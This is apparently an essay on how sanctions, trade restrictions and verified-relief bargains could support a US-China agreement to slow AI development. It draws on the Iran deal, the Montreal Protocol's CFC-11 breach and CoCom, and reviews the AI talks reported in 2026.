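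Iran's nuclear programme is probably the best-known case in which economic pressure preceded an agreement. American and European sanctions cut Iran's oil exports by roughly half from 2012, and in 2015 Iran accepted tight limits on enriching uranium and extensive inspections. But under the sanctions it had increased the number of its centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, to about 19,000. The talks made progress only after the United States indicated it would accept some enrichment. Pressure may have brought Iran to negotiate, but the other side also had to offer terms Iran could accept.

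### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 shows how trade restrictions can help build an agreement. It limited and later phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, including chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators and insulating foam. From 1990 its members stopped importing CFCs from countries outside the treaty, and they later stopped exporting CFCs to those countries too.

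A country could avoid these restrictions by joining the treaty, or by following the same rules from outside if the members agreed that it was doing so. The restrictions therefore depended on a country's conduct rather than its identity. The economist Scott Barrett argues in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that the restrictions made joining attractive enough for the treaty to largely enforce itself.

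Poorer countries also had ten more years to phase out CFCs, and from 1990 a fund helped them pay for it. The fund's first three-year budget was $160 million, with another $80 million if China and India joined the protocol. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Every UN member had ratified the protocol by 2009. The offer of money makes it hard to tell how much the trade restrictions achieved on their own.

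The Montreal Protocol later faced a serious breach. Montzka and colleagues (2018) showed that the concentration of the chemical CFC-11 had been falling only about half as fast since 2012 as before. They calculated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or 25%, although countries had reported almost no production since 2006.

Rigby and colleagues (2019) then used measuring stations in South Korea and Japan to look for the source. Emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, with most of the increase coming from around Shandong and Hebei provinces. This accounted for at least 40% to 60% of the global increase. The researchers couldn't locate the rest, partly because much of the world has no such monitoring.

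Investigators from an environmental group found Chinese foam manufacturers who admitted using CFC-11. The Chinese government inspected factories and closed illegal plants. Global emissions fell by 26% between 2018 and 2019, to about 52,000 tonnes, close to their level before the increase. In eastern China they fell to about 5,000 tonnes, below the 2008–2012 average of 7,200 tonnes.

The other members didn't have to impose trade penalties, perhaps because the Chinese government gained little from the illegal production and didn't want to defend it. It might defend a secret AI programme of its own much more stubbornly.

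The breach also lasted five or six years before scientists reported it, but an AI agreement may have to detect and respond to one within months. A training run leaves no trace abroad comparable to CFC-11, which mixes into air that anyone can sample.

The protocol's generous terms would also be harder to copy in an AI agreement. The United States lost no security when Chinese refrigerator makers got ten extra years to comply, but giving Chinese AI companies extra time would let a strategic rival catch up.

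### CoCom and the Toshiba case

The United States and its allies set up CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, in 1949 to keep militarily useful technology from the Soviet Union and other communist countries. It had no treaty, and its members, who numbered 17 by the 1980s, decided by consensus which exports to restrict. The Soviet Union couldn't join, and CoCom never offered to lift the restrictions in exchange for limits on Soviet weapons.

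Between 1982 and 1984, a Toshiba subsidiary sold the Soviet Union four large machine tools for about $17 million. The tools could shape submarine propellers very precisely, and the Norwegian state arms company Kongsberg supplied the computers that controlled them. The sellers got export licences by describing the machines as simpler models. An employee of a Japanese trading company involved in the deal reported it to CoCom in 1985, but the public didn't learn of it until 1987.

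Toshiba's chairman and president resigned, and Congress barred the subsidiary and Kongsberg's trading company from selling to the United States for three years. These penalties fell on the sellers, and the Soviet Union kept the machines. American officials said the machines had helped the Soviet navy build quieter submarines, but they may have exaggerated the damage, because Soviet submarines had started to become quieter before the machines arrived.

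CoCom slowed the spread of advanced electronics to the Soviet bloc, and it didn't prevent arms control, since the superpowers signed the INF Treaty only months after the Toshiba scandal. But complying with the treaty wouldn't have freed the Soviet Union from the embargo, so the embargo gave it no additional reason to comply. CoCom began to reward changes in behaviour only shortly before it disbanded in 1994. It removed Hungary from its list of restricted countries in 1992, after Hungary had adopted its own export controls.

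Today's chip controls resemble CoCom more closely than the Montreal Protocol, because China can't end them by slowing its AI development.

### Relief in exchange for verified restraint

The US government could change this by promising to relax some controls for as long as China kept to a verified slowdown. The earlier formula for deterrence shows what this promise might achieve. Suppose controls make China worse off by 0.3 on Gan's illustrative scale, in which a successful breakout is worth 3.2, restraint 2.5 and a race 1.0.

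| Arrangement | Undetected breakout | Restraint | Race after detection | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controls stay whatever China does | 2.9 | 2.2 | 0.7 | 32% |
| Controls end, but return if China is caught cheating | 3.2 | 2.5 | 0.7 | 28% |
| Controls end and cannot be restored | 3.2 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 32% |

Permanent controls make China worse off whether it cheats or complies, so they don't change the comparison between the two. Controls that end if China complies make cheating less attractive. If the harm to China from these controls is 1.0 instead of 0.3, the chance of detection needed to deter cheating falls to 22%. Permanent controls may well do particular harm to a secret breakout, in which case they would deter cheating more than the table shows.

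The last row describes the danger of releasing physical chips, which keep working after deliveries stop. If the United States released 50,000 chips a month and inspectors found a breach after six months, China would lose only future deliveries. It would keep the 300,000 chips it had already received and could use them in its breakout.

The US could limit this loss by sending chips in small batches, each conditional on a recent inspection. It could also offer rented computing in a third country, which the operator can switch off the same day. But the easier relief is to withdraw, the less it is worth to a government that fears being cut off. China would probably value chipmaking machines much more than chips, because the machines would help it make its own. The US would find the machines especially hard to take back, although they need foreign parts and servicing.

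### Why each side has to believe the other

Offering relief from trade restrictions also works only if China trusts the United States to keep its promise. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran is a discouraging precedent. The United States withdrew in 2018 and restored its sanctions, even though international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the deal's limits. Iran later enriched uranium far beyond those limits. Chinese negotiators would want to know what would stop another president from withdrawing from their agreement.

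If Congress writes some of the controls into law, it would have to agree to the relief in advance. But its agreement might make the promise harder for a later president to break.

The United States has the opposite worry, that China would collect the benefits and continue its research in secret. Starting small would help with both fears. For example, China might open one data centre to inspection in return for one batch of chips, and each government would lose little if the other failed to deliver. But small exchanges build trust slowly, and supporters of a slowdown don't think there is much time.

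### The talks since September 2026

The United States and China haven't discussed such a trade in public, and their talks on AI concern accidents. On 20 September, in New York, American officials proposed that each country warn the other of AI incidents that threaten national security, according to the Ukrainian site LB.ua. Trump and Xi met in Washington later that week. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

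The White House announced an incident channel and a separate dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with a further exchange due by November. It didn't say when the channel would start or which incidents would count.

Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that one likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into computer systems in either country. Both governments would first have to require their own companies to report such incidents. The channel can't verify a slowdown, because a warning would depend on a government's willingness to report its own accident, but it might stop one side from mistaking a runaway agent for an attack.

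On 10 November Bessent said he expected the next round to include an exchange of methods for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that a week later there was still no public information about who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

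Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent announced afterwards that they had agreed on human control of military AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported that Xi had called for the two countries to work together to keep AI under human control.

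Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reported that the Trump administration tightened its limits on rented computing in the same week. Bessent said competition had nothing to do with the agreement on military AI. The reports of the Shenzhen summit don't mention a formal session of the AI dialogue, and it is unclear whether the exchange due by November took place.
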